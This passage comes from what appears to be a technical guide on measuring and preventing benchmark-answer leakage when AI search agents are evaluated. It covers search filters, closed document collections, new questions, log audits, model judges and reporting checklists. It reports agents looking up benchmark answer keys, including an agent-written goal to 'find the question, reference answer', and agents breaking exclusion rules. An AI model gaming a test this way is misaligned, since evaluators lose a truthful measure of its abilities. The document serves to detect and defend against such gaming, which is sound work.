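1. The search tool adds the cutoff to the query before sending it to a database such as PubMed.
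2. When the records come back, the tool checks every date again and drops any record from after the cutoff.
3. The tool removes links to papers that cite each record. A database keeps adding such links to old records, so a paper from 2015 might otherwise lead the agent to the seed paper, whose title could reveal the finding.
4. A blocklist rejects the seed paper's DOI, its PubMed identifiers and its publisher's addresses. The date check should already exclude the paper, so this is a second line of defence in case its date is wrong.
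5. General web search is off. The agent can download the NHANES data, but its command line can reach only allowlisted sites for data and software.

After each run, an audit searches two other databases for every paper the agent encountered or cited from memory, and flags any that first appeared after the cutoff.

None of the 8,071 records that the tools returned across 17,429 calls had a date after the cutoff. This shows that the tools enforced the reported dates consistently, but not that the dates were right. Li and colleagues found that databases sometimes listed 1 January 2026 as the date when the month and day were missing. A paper from September 2026 could therefore appear eight months older than it was and pass a June cutoff. Rechecking the same date wouldn't catch the error, so the tool has to consult another source or reject records with only a year, which would also remove some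 papers that did appear in January.

A paper may also have several correct dates, because its authors can post a preprint months before a journal publishes it online and later in print. Li and colleagues used the earliest date when choosing their tasks, and excluded 95 candidates because of earlier preprints. When an agent retrieves a paper, the earliest date can be misleading because a preprint posted in May might have been revised in August, so the tool should also check which version it returns.

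Such a strict limit also blocks useful searches, such as looking for a forum post that explains an error in the survey data or for another copy of a file when a server is down. Li and colleagues report that agents often failed to find an alternative when a data source stopped working. They don't say whether general web search would have helped, but a human analyst would certainly have tried it. They also acknowledge that the sites an agent can reach may still contain the answer.

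Even with perfect search controls, an agent could guess a correct answer without working it out from the data. Without tools, the models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks by prediction. With data and tools, they passed between 56% and 95%. Running both conditions shows how much the agents gained from the data and tools, and keeps evaluators from mistaking a good guess for a leak or an analysis.

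### Human review of every address

Zhao and colleagues tested their agents on First Proof, two sets of ten research-level mathematics problems whose solutions are public. The agents could search the web, but a person had to approve each address before its content could enter the system's research notes. The reviewer rejected official solutions, papers and forum posts that described them, mirrors, and any other source that revealed the proof strategy. Zhao and colleagues report that no page with a reference solution passed this review. Human experts judged 8 of the 10 answers correct in each set.

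They considered a prompt or a fixed blocklist inadequate because a normally harmless site may have a page about the exact problem. A human reviewer can reject just that page, which removes less legitimate material than blocking the whole site. The reviewer can also catch a paraphrased solution that an exact text match would miss.

The reviewer must understand the solution well enough to recognise part of it in different notation, and may still make mistakes or reject too many pages. A standard lemma could be fair background for one proof and the main idea of another, so two reviewers should judge some of the same pages separately to show how consistently they apply the rule. The harness should also withhold search snippets until a reviewer has checked them, since a snippet can reveal as much as a page.

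Human review takes too much time for all but small tests. Reviewing the 8,071 records from BioStudyBench at one minute each would take about 135 hours. The wait for each decision would also count toward the agent's running time unless the evaluator stopped the clock. For larger tests, it makes more sense to filter pages automatically and have a person review only the doubtful ones.

### Combining and testing the controls

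The best combination of controls depends on what the agent needs from the web. If it needs only scientific literature, the BioStudyBench design is the best starting point, because a database has identifiers and dates that ordinary web pages often lack. General search benchmarks such as BrowseComp need filters on results and pages for known hosts and for text that matches the question. A date cutoff can also help there if the questions don't depend on recent material. Clear instructions are useful in every case because they specify which kinds of research are legitimate and reduce the number of attempts that the filters have to stop.

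A refused request should return a plain message that the page is unavailable. If the message mentions that the page contains benchmark answers, the agent learns that it is taking a test and that an answer key exists.

Evaluators can test most filters without running the agent again. They can take the pages that agents opened in earlier runs, have people label them as leaks or ordinary research, and pass them through the filter. This shows how many leaks the filter misses and how many legitimate pages it removes. The number of legitimate pages removed is often unknown, as in the *OracleProto* audit, which covered only results the filter had kept.

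Old pages can't show how an agent will react to a refusal, so a small trial with the filters on is still necessary. The harness should save every refused query and page in a location the agent can't read, and someone should review a random sample. If 60 out of 200 refused pages are harmless, the filter is blocking a lot of ordinary research, and the agent's score may be too low for reasons unrelated to leakage.

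## Fixed document collections and newly written questions

Filters on the open web miss some leaks and block some legitimate pages. An evaluator can avoid much of this by replacing the web with a closed collection of documents that every agent searches, or by writing questions about facts so recent that nobody has had time to copy the answers. A closed collection controls what an agent can retrieve, but only new questions deal with what the model already knows.

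### Building BrowseComp-Plus

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a closed document collection for BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions came with answers but no supporting pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and told it to find web pages that supported each clue. This failed for 124 questions, and for another 137 the team couldn't download at least one of the pages.

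Fourteen university students spent over 400 hours checking the other 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the pages together were enough to answer the question. If they weren't, the students searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.

The collection also needed distractors, because otherwise almost any search would have found the right page. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team downloaded up to 100 Google results for each query. The final collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has, on average, about 6 documents with supporting evidence and 76 distractors.

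### Separating the search tool from the agent

On the live web, a score reflects both the agent and a commercial search engine that outsiders can't inspect. With a closed collection, an evaluator can change the agent or the search engine while keeping the other fixed. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares embeddings. They also asked each model the questions without search.

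| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (high) | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

Replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the better search tool, more than doubled the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Opus 4 with BM25 but lower with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A score difference between agents that use different search engines may therefore be due as much to the engines as to the agents.

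When given all the supporting documents directly, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its errors when it had to search must have come from not finding the evidence. These models are now old, but the collection is still in use and hasn't changed. *CORE* (November 2026) tests newer agents on the same 830 questions and documents.

### What a closed collection leaves out

Agents searching BrowseComp-Plus don't encounter interactive pages, videos or recently changed sites. BrowseComp-Plus removed 42 questions that depended on Google Maps. Every remaining question has its answer somewhere in the collection, which is not true of questions people ask in real life. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's live search, 10 points lower than with the better search tool for the fixed collection, so scores on the fixed collection are poor predictors of scores with live search.

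Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, argue that small collections built around a benchmark's questions are a limited test of whether a search method works elsewhere. Their test uses ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents meant for training language models. ClimbMix was not built to answer BrowseComp questions, so the test includes only 80 of them, 43 with changes.

A closed collection can also contain leaks. The distractors in BrowseComp-Plus came from Google searches for parts of the test questions, which is also how agents find leaked copies. Chen and colleagues describe no step for removing pages that quote the benchmark. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a somewhat reassuring experiment in *LiveBrowseComp*. They removed every document labelled as supporting an answer and let six models search the rest. Even the best model answered only 9.4% of the questions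 correctly in at least one of four attempts. If many distractors had contained answers, the scores would probably have been higher.

Collections taken from general web crawls need checking too. *K2-Horizon* searches its training data for eight-token sequences that also appear in benchmark questions and deletes the matching documents, but this misses paraphrases and translations.

Comparing embeddings can catch paraphrases, though the result depends on the threshold. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) set a removal threshold of 0.90 for similarity to questions from two mathematics tests, then reported that nothing left in its collection exceeded 0.90. This shows only that the removal step worked. The closest remaining match scored 0.898, and someone would have to read such near misses to find out whether they reveal an answer. They would have to do this only once, because a closed collection doesn't change.

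### New questions in LiveBrowseComp

LiveBrowseComp, released in May 2026, has 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Fan and colleagues took recent events from six sources covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. They dropped widely reported events, which a model might learn about quickly, and facts that were likely to change.

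Annotators then wrote questions that take several steps to answer. In one, the agent has to identify a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and use its severity score to find an older flaw in an email marketing tool. The answer is the year 2020, but the agent can't work it out without the recent fact. Other people tested each question, and the team discarded it if any of three searchers solved it within 30 minutes or if older pages could replace all the recent ones.

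Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. On BrowseComp, six models scored between 20.4% and 44.5% without tools, with MiniMax M2.5 the highest. Those figures count a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, so an average attempt would score lower. The next table gives scores with search tools, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
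|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
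| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The drop in scores is roughly 25 to 40 points in the abstract but ranges from 13.8 to 35.8 points in the table. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth. With 335 questions, a score near 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 points, so the order of the top six is uncertain.

Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to models no longer being able to rely on what they already know. As evidence, they report that human searchers solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which suggests the new questions aren't harder for people.

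Memory probably explains only part of the drop in scores. On BrowseComp-Plus, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without tools and GLM 5.0 answered 21.3%, yet the drops in their scores in the table differ by only 2 points. Search engines may also cover recent, obscure pages poorly. BrowseComp's answers had also already leaked onto the web, which would have raised the older scores.

Scores also depend on the harness. Pang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on LiveBrowseComp in their own harness and got 48.1%, about 10 points more than Fan and colleagues did. Scores on the two benchmarks are comparable only if they come from the same harness.

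### Searching to confirm a remembered answer

Fan and colleagues studied how often agents search for what they already suspect by tracing where the key information in each search query the agents wrote on BrowseComp-Plus first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result.

With the supporting documents removed, the models did worse than with no search tool. On average, the share of questions they got right in at least one of four attempts was 26.1% without the tool and 6.2% with it. For MiniMax M2.5, it was 44.5% without the tool and 8.0% with it. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search largely to confirm guesses, and abandon correct ones when they find no support. The instructions may account for some of the difference. Models without tools were told to make their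 best guess when uncertain, whereas those given the standard search prompt were told to avoid unsupported speculation.

Blocking leaked pages therefore doesn't correct for answers the agent already remembers. If an agent remembers an answer and finds an independent page that agrees with it, rerunning the test with leaked pages blocked will correctly show no inflation from retrieval, but the score will still overstate the agent's ability to find information it doesn't know.

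The share of questions a model can answer without retrieval depends on the model and the benchmark. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp without retrieval. On the 80 adapted BrowseComp-Plus questions, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that the newer GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% without tools and 85.0% with them. On HotpotQA, a 2018 benchmark whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia, the same model scored 89.7% without tools and 94.6% with them, so search added only about 5 points.

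*DeepStress* (2026) concludes that evaluating search agents on HotpotQA requires a no-search baseline. Without search, most of the models it tested scored close to zero on BrowseComp-Plus, far below GPT-6.1 Sol's result. Because baselines can differ this much between models, evaluators should measure one for each new model.

The baseline also allows a rough correction. Let S be the score with search and M the score without it. If the agent still gets every question it knew right when it searches, its accuracy on the others is

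(S − M) / (1 − M)

With the better search tool, GPT-5 gains (0.701 − 0.262) / (1 − 0.262), or about 59%, of the accuracy it lacked without tools. For gpt-oss-120B the figure is 41%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 27 points to 18. A better comparison keeps the results for each question and uses only the questions that no agent could answer in several attempts without tools. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp, but this comparison is useful whether or not they were.

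### Making new questions from old ones

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the benefit of a model's memory by changing the facts. The method, SeedRG, starts with an existing question, its answer and its supporting passages.

1. A language model maps the reasoning as a graph, in which the entities are points and the relations between them are lines.
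2. It replaces each entity with an unfamiliar one of the same type, and makes the same replacements in the question, answer and passages. For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about a band called Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the answer changes from Italian-Scottish to Galician-Welsh.
3. The program compares the old and new graphs and discards the question if their structure differs.
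4. A model tries the question three times without the passages. If it gets the answer even once, the program chooses new entities and tries again.

On HotpotQA, this cut GPT-5's accuracy without documents from 50.0% to 1.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 45.9% to 13.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 31.1% to 4.1%. The test had 74 questions, so GPT-5's 1.4% represents one correct answer. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy without documents originally ranged from 31% to 78% across all three of their benchmarks, but their results table goes up to 82%.

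Accuracy also fell when models were given the right documents, from 83.8% to 43.2% for GPT-5. Memory may have helped models answer the original questions even with the documents. But the replacements may also have made some passages confusing or inconsistent, which a matching graph wouldn't reveal. Evaluators should read a sample of the new questions before relying on them.

SeedRG also needs a closed collection, because no real website mentions Mellow Vibes Harmony. SeedRG can test how an agent finds and combines documents, but not how the agent handles the web.

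### Cost, realism and shelf life

New questions are exposed to leakage once they are published. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows recent models answering one test question and then writing out others from the same test, sometimes with worked solutions. One model reproduced a programming task, including its original typo. LiveBrowseComp's questions are on Hugging Face, so an agent without filters may also be able to look them up.

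Replacing the questions regularly is expensive if people write them. Each question in LiveBrowseComp had to remain unsolved after three people had searched for half an hour each. For the 335 questions that passed, this test took at least 500 hours of work, or about $4,800 at the reported pay of $9.60 an hour. That excludes writing the questions, the other checks and all the rejected questions.

Generating questions automatically saves human labour but takes computing time. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used about 40,000 GPU hours to generate 800 questions involving facts from 2026. In a sample of 400, 87.8% passed all the human checks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. The team plans to update the benchmark every year and remove questions that most leading models can answer without tools. This would remove questions that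 models have memorised, but not those whose answers have only appeared online.

| Option | Cost | Realism | Repeatability | How long it stays clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions, filtered web | Low at first, then regular upkeep | High | Low, because pages and rankings change | Already exposed, and new copies keep appearing |
| Old questions, closed collection | High once, then cheap to run | Moderate | High | Documents stay clean after a thorough check, but models learn the answers |
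| New questions, live web | High for every new set | High | Low | Until copies spread or models train on the facts |
| Rewritten questions, closed collection | Low, apart from checking | Low | High | Until models train on them, but new versions are cheap |

A closed collection is the best choice for comparing models or search tools over time, if every result comes with a no-search baseline. Writing new questions and testing all the agents within a few days of each other is better for supporting claims about finding new information on the live web. An evaluator can also save the supporting pages and a large set of distractors while writing the questions, so that later agents can take the same test on the saved pages. The questions need replacing when no-search scores rise.

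## Checking the logs and reporting the result

Filters miss some leaks, and even a closed collection can contain a copied question, so an evaluator still has to search the trajectories after a run. It is best to run a small trial and search its logs first. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on TAU-bench runs when a log search revealed test examples in the agent's prompt.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or fail can't show whether an agent solved a task or looked up the answer. But people can't read everything. According to Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, some evaluations use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. A practical audit therefore runs the cheap checks first:

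1. Save every query, address and returned text.
2. Match the addresses against known sources of leaks.
3. Match the text against the test questions and solutions.
4. Have a language model judge whether the text exposed the answer.
5. Have people check a sample, including runs that no detector flagged.

### Saving what the agent saw

The log should include every search result with its snippet, even if the agent never opened the link. It should also include the agent's instructions, because an auditor can't otherwise tell whether the agent broke a rule. Kirgis and colleagues recommend saving what the grader received, its scoring rules and its decision.

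Some page-reading tools pass the page to a second model, along with a goal written by the agent, and return only an extract or summary. In one case from Pang and colleagues, the goal began "Find the question, reference answer, and any context". The harness should save the goal, the original page and the returned text. A summary may give the answer but leave out the question's wording, so a text search of the summary alone could miss the leak. The harness has to save the page during the run, since it may change or disappear later.

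### Matching addresses

Han and colleagues used a checker that is a few lines of Python. It flags a question if any retrieved URL contains both "huggingface" and a short form of the benchmark's name, such as "gpqa" or "hle" (for Humanity's Last Exam), but it doesn't read the page itself.

Matching text in addresses makes the check fast and easy to reproduce, but it can flag harmless datasets and miss real leaks. The letters "hle" also occur in "athlete", so the check would flag a Hugging Face dataset about athletes, while missing a copy of the exam named "humanitys-last-exam". The comparison is also case-sensitive, so it misses "HLE" unless the addresses are converted to lower case first. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the checker covers only a narrow range of Hugging Face sources.

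A longer list of addresses finds more leaks but also produces many more false alarms. Wang and colleagues matched addresses against dozens of patterns and published counts that show how often a question with a match also had answer leakage.

| Benchmark | Questions with an address match | With answer leakage |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 1,556 | 507 (33%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 162 | 42 (26%) |
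| Medbullets | 95 | 9 (9%) |
| MedQA | 401 | 34 (8%) |
| HLE-149 | 72 | 3 (4%) |
| MedXpertQA | 994 | 23 (2%) |

On MedXpertQA, an evaluator who treated every address match as a leak would have overstated answer leakage more than fortyfold, so a match is only a reason to read the page. Wang and colleagues assume that a leaked page always follows a suspicious link, so every question they count as having answer leakage also had an address match. Their counts may leave out leaks on sites that weren't on the list, which is why the absence of a match is no reason to skip a page.

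### Matching text

A text search compares what the agent retrieved with the test. When a benchmark's answers are long, such as programs, evaluators can search for pieces of the reference solution. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Agent2World* to check a system that turns written descriptions into working simulations. One of the system's agents searches the web for missing details. Without that agent, the system's overall score on one benchmark fell from 0.48 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 matches random play and 1 matches a planner with the true simulation. One possible explanation is that the agent had found the reference programs online.

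For each task, Hu and colleagues joined all the retrieved text, split it and the reference solution at spaces, and looked for any run of ten tokens that appeared in both. They found none in the 32 tasks of ByteSized32, the 18 of the Code World Models Benchmark or the 101 of Text2World.

The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the check covered only what got past the system's blocklist, which already excluded the benchmarks' own pages. The check could also miss a complete copy of a program. Some web pages put a number before every line of code, and most lines contain fewer than ten tokens, so the numbers would interrupt nearly every run of matching tokens. Different spacing has a similar effect, because "a+b" is one token and "a + b" is three. An evaluator should remove line numbers and standardise the spacing, then test the check on a page known to contain a solution.

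Matching the solution doesn't work for short answers. A page that mentions Leeds is hardly suspicious just because the answer to a question is "Leeds". For such benchmarks, it is better to search for the question. Wang and colleagues find the longest stretch of characters that the question and the retrieved text have in common, and divide its length by the length of the question:

overlap = length of the longest common substring / length of the question

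An exact copy scores 1. But if a website changes the patient's age in the middle of a 600-character question, the score falls to about 0.5, although nearly all the text is the same. Short questions can score too high. "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" has 52 characters, so a 130-character question ending with it would score 0.4 against almost any page of medical practice questions. Adding up all the long shared stretches helps with small edits, and removing stock phrases beforehand helps with short questions.

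### Why paraphrases escape

Exact matching finds copied wording, but a leak can carry the same information in different words. Suppose the winners of a competition wrote, "We fed the model the entire notebook at once and had it predict where each text cell belonged." A knowledge base might condense this to "Process all cells jointly, then estimate the relative position of every markdown block." The two sentences give the same advice but have only the word "the" in common.

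Requiring a shorter run of matching words would still miss this pair, and it would produce false alarms from any two texts on the same subject. For the same reason, a text search can miss summaries that an agent writes to save room during a long run. For a knowledge base, a record of where each entry came from is much better evidence than a text search. For web pages, a person or an automated system has to judge the meaning.

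### Asking a model whether the answer was exposed

Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the test question, its correct answer and the retrieved text. They instructed it to report answer leakage only if the text contained long verbatim passages from the question and explicitly paired them with the correct answer. Using the model as a judge cost $221, more than half as much as running the main agent.

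The precision of such a detector is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of real leaks that it flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision.

On Medbullets, Wang and colleagues labelled the first 160 questions by hand and found that the judge had 100% precision and 83.3% recall. On MedQA, they checked only what the judge had flagged, so they could measure precision but not recall. They report the MedQA precision as 94.85% in the text and 94.87% in a table. The table's figure is probably right, because the judge flagged 39 steps and 37 out of 39 is 94.87%.

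These error rates can correct an observed leakage rate:

corrected rate = observed rate × precision / recall

The judge flagged 9 of the 298 Medbullets questions, or 3.0%. Allowing for missed cases raises the estimate to about 3.6% (3.0% × 1.00 / 0.833), or roughly 11 questions.

The correction is rough because it applies error rates measured on individual steps to whole questions. The recall figure also rests on very few leaks. The judge flagged only 10 steps in all of Medbullets, so the recall of 83.3% must be 5 out of 6 or 10 out of 12. If it is 5 out of 6, the 95% interval for recall runs from 36% to over 99%, and the corrected leakage rate could be from 3% to about 8%.

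The strict instructions explain the high precision, but they also make the judge miss some real leaks. One agent opened an old evaluation log in which a record contained a question's number, 79, and a previous solver's extracted answer. The judge would probably call such a record legitimate if it didn't repeat the question, and would probably also pass a paraphrased question or a forum post that discusses the answer. An evaluator can add a second prompt to check whether the text reveals the answer because somebody had already solved or published this particular task, and send the flagged cases to a person.

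Pang and colleagues counted a leak only when a pattern match and a model judge agreed. This reduces false alarms but misses any leak that either one misses. If the pattern match caught 90% of leaks and the judge caught 83%, and their errors were independent, the combination would catch about 75%. The leakage rates in the study are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

A judge that works well on one benchmark may not work as well on another. Mohl and colleagues built detectors for four kinds of benchmark flaw, including access to the correct answer, and compared them with human labels. Performance varied substantially with the benchmark, the kind of flaw and the model doing the judging. Natural runs contained so few clear violations that the team had to create artificial ones to develop the detectors. An evaluator can test a judge in a similar way by inserting known leaks, some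 copied and some reworded, into a few old trajectories and counting how many the judge finds.

### Having people check a sample

People should read all the flagged runs if there are only a few dozen, and a random sample of the unflagged runs. Reading the flagged runs gives the precision of the flagging method, and the unflagged sample is needed to estimate its recall.

Suppose that a judge flags 50 of 1,000 runs and reviewers confirm 48. They then read 200 of the other 950 and find 2 leaks. At that rate, the judge missed about 9.5 leaks in all, so its recall is 48 / (48 + 9.5), or 83%. Because this estimate is based on only two missed leaks, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 96%. Reviewers can improve the estimate by reading more of the unflagged runs that had an address match, because missed leaks are more likely there. The calculation must then weight each group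 by its size.

As with a knowledge base, finding no leaks in a random sample of n runs rules out a leakage rate above about 3/n, but only if reviewers miss nothing. If a reviewer recognises a leak with probability s, the limit rises to about 3/(ns). Mohl and colleagues assume that people catch 80% of violations and automated detectors catch 50%. They conclude that ruling out a rate above 5% takes about 75 clean runs read by people or 120 checked by a detector. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 375 clean runs read by people.

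Reviewers also need a way to record doubtful cases. Mohl and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 3:

- **0:** no evidence of a violation.
- **1:** ambiguous evidence.
- **2:** a clear violation that doesn't seem to have affected the result.
- **3:** a clear violation that changed whether runs passed.

The agent that found the African author's dates before it came across the answer key would probably get a 2. In the final test of the detectors, the reviewers could see the detectors' output, which helped them find problems they might have overlooked but may also have influenced their decisions. To measure recall fairly, some reviewers should read the sample before they see the judge's verdicts.

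### Scoring the flagged runs

After the audit, the evaluator has to decide what to do with the flagged runs. Suppose an agent answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The audit flags 50 questions, 45 of which the agent got right. The evaluator then blocks the leaking sources and reruns all 50, and the agent gets 25 right.

| Treatment of the flagged runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them as they are | 600 / 1,000 | 60.0% |
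| Replace them with the blocked rerun | (555 + 25) / 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Count them as failures | 555 / 1,000 | 55.5% |
| Drop them | 555 / 950 | 58.4% |

**Keeping them** is fair if the score is meant to show how often users would get a correct answer with the whole web available, or if the audit found only links to the benchmark. Otherwise the 60.0% belongs in the report only as the score before correction.

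**Rerunning them** gives the best estimate of what the agent could do without the leak. The evaluator must still be able to run the same version of the agent and block the source, and needs the same repeated runs and control questions used to measure inflation. Rerunning corrects only for the leaks that the audit found. If the detectors caught 83% of leaks and the missed leaks helped the agent as much as the caught ones, the full correction would be 2.0 / 0.83, or 2.4 points, and the score would be 57.6%.

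**Counting flagged runs as failures** is a fair penalty when the agent knew the rule and could have obeyed it, as in PaperBench. It is harsh when an ordinary search returned the answer in a snippet that the agent hadn't looked for. It also penalizes agents for false alarms. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* forbids "git log" and "git show", for example. A text search of the whole trace could fail an agent that only opened a manual mentioning one of those commands, so the search should cover only the commands the agent ran.

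**Dropping the flagged questions** requires no new runs, but it assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the others. In this example, that would mean getting about 29 of the 50 right without the leak, but the agent got 25. Dropping is reasonable when a rerun is impossible and the flagged questions seem typical. To compare several agents, the evaluator should drop every question that leaked for any of them, so the scores cover the same questions.

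The way flagged runs are treated can change how agents rank. Another agent that scored 57.0% with no leaks would beat this one if flagged runs counted as failures, but lose to it under the other three treatments. The evaluator should therefore choose the main treatment before seeing the scores. Publishing the counts of flagged and correct answers lets readers calculate the scores under most of the other treatments.

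### Agents that hide their logs

Many commercial agents don't provide a full trajectory. Gemini Deep Research, for example, gave Wang and colleagues the URLs it had visited and a summary of its findings, but little information about its searches, so they could check only the visited pages.

This method can miss leaks. The answer to the question about the African author appeared in a search snippet, so a list of visited pages would not have revealed the leak. A page may also have changed since the run. If somebody has added the answer, the auditor will record a leak that never happened. And a visit doesn't show that the agent used what was on the page.

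Summaries are a poor substitute for full logs. Mohl and colleagues describe BenchGuard, an automated tool for finding flaws in benchmarks. On one benchmark, giving BenchGuard the full agent logs raised one model's recall from 83.3% to 91.7%. On another, only summaries were available, and they didn't help consistently.

Han and colleagues suggest that companies that won't publish full trajectories could release abstracts of them. An abstract would tell readers how the agent generally works, but it probably wouldn't include the sentence that gave away an answer. Readers would learn more if the company ran a published detector on its complete logs and reported the counts, or let an outside auditor do so under a confidentiality agreement. Some evaluators don't need the logs. If the agent accepts a blocklist, as Perplexity's did, they can measure the effect of a known source by blocking it. If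 it doesn't, they can get a rough idea of how much leakage could matter by comparing the agent's scores with and without search, since leaks can't add more than a little if the two scores are close.

### Publishing logs without spreading the answers

Publishing full logs lets other people find leaks that the evaluator missed, but it also puts the answers back on the web. Pang and colleagues found that agents do read them there. Han and colleagues released all their logs and also asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or gated. They acknowledge that restricting these copies may make their study harder to reproduce.

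Evaluators can reduce the risk of spreading answers by preparing two versions of the logs. The public version would be a table with a row for each question, listing its number, each detector's output, the type of source, and the result before and after the rerun. It would omit the question, the answer and the URL of the leaking page, but readers could still recalculate every score from it. The full logs would go into an encrypted archive for researchers who agree not to repost them. There is much less reason to withhold the full logs if the test questions and their answers are already widely available.

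Evaluators should keep the complete logs even if they publish nothing, because a better detector may later find leaks in them, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam.

### A reporting checklist

A report should define its leakage rate, because different definitions can give very different figures for the same run. On Medbullets, the 10 steps with answer leakage give a rate of 3.0% when divided by the number of questions, but 0.3% when divided by the total number of agent steps. The report should also say whether the rate counts attempts to find an answer or cases in which the agent retrieved one. Pang and colleagues describe their rate in a table as the share of trajectories "attempting to access" benchmark material, although their method also requires the returned text to match the question.

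The last column below fills in the checklist for the invented agent with 1,000 questions.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What a high score is meant to show | The agent can answer new research questions using the web |
| Knowledge sources | Everything the agent could read, including stored notes and files | Live web search; no knowledge base; empty disk at the start of each run |
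| Exclusion rule | What counted as leakage, and what the agent was told | Copies of the questions and anything written by people solving them; the prompt said the same |
| Filters | What each tool blocked, with the list attached | Dataset hosts blocked in search and page visits; code interpreter offline |
| Dates | Benchmark release, model version, test dates and any search cutoff | Released in March 2026; tested 10–12 October 2026; no cutoff |
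| Detection | Each detector, its error rates and how many runs people read | Address match, text match and model judge; people read 250 runs |
| Leakage rate | Numerator, denominator and corrected estimate | 50 of 1,000 questions flagged; about 5.8% after correction |
| Scores | Before and after, with the treatment of flagged runs | 60.0% before; 58.0% after one blocked rerun of all 50 |
| Baseline | The score without retrieval | 31.0% |
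| Logs | What is public and who can see the rest | Table for each question public; full logs on request |

An agent with a prepared knowledge base also needs a manifest of what the knowledge base contains. If an item doesn't apply or nobody checked it, the report should say which, because readers can't tell from a blank entry.

### Questions for a paper that reports none of this

A paper with no leakage audit may still have a sound result. Readers can often judge how much to worry about leakage by asking a few questions.

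- **Could the agent reach the answers?** Look for web access, package downloads, a project's history or a library of past solutions, then search for one of the test questions online. If the agent had no retrieval tools and a clean disk, training contamination is the main concern.
- **What did the model score without retrieval?** If it scored 85% without search and 87% with it, leaks probably added only about 2 points. If it went from 20% to 60%, they could have added much more.
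- **What does "we checked for contamination" mean?** It may refer to the model's training data or to a programming error in the agent's own code. Neither check covers retrieved pages.
- **Did every system face the same restrictions?** In the main results from Pang and colleagues, some scores come from their own filtered harness and others from the original developers' reports. A gap between two such scores may partly reflect the difference in filters.
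- **Is the lead larger than leakage could plausibly explain?** In the BrowseComp audit, leaks added between 0.1 and 5.1 points, so an unaudited lead of 2 points there means little. On SWE-bench Pro, sealing the repository and restricting the web lowered one model's score by more than 20 points.
- **Where did the knowledge base come from?** Ask for the list of sources and the date of the newest one. If the builders can't produce a list, nobody can rule out that it contains solutions to the test.
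- **Can anyone read the trajectories?** If they are public, search them for the benchmark's name, "ground truth", "gold answer" and the names of dataset hosts. This takes a few minutes and would have found several of the leaks in the BrowseComp audit. If they aren't public, ask the evaluators to run the same search and report how many runs it matched.
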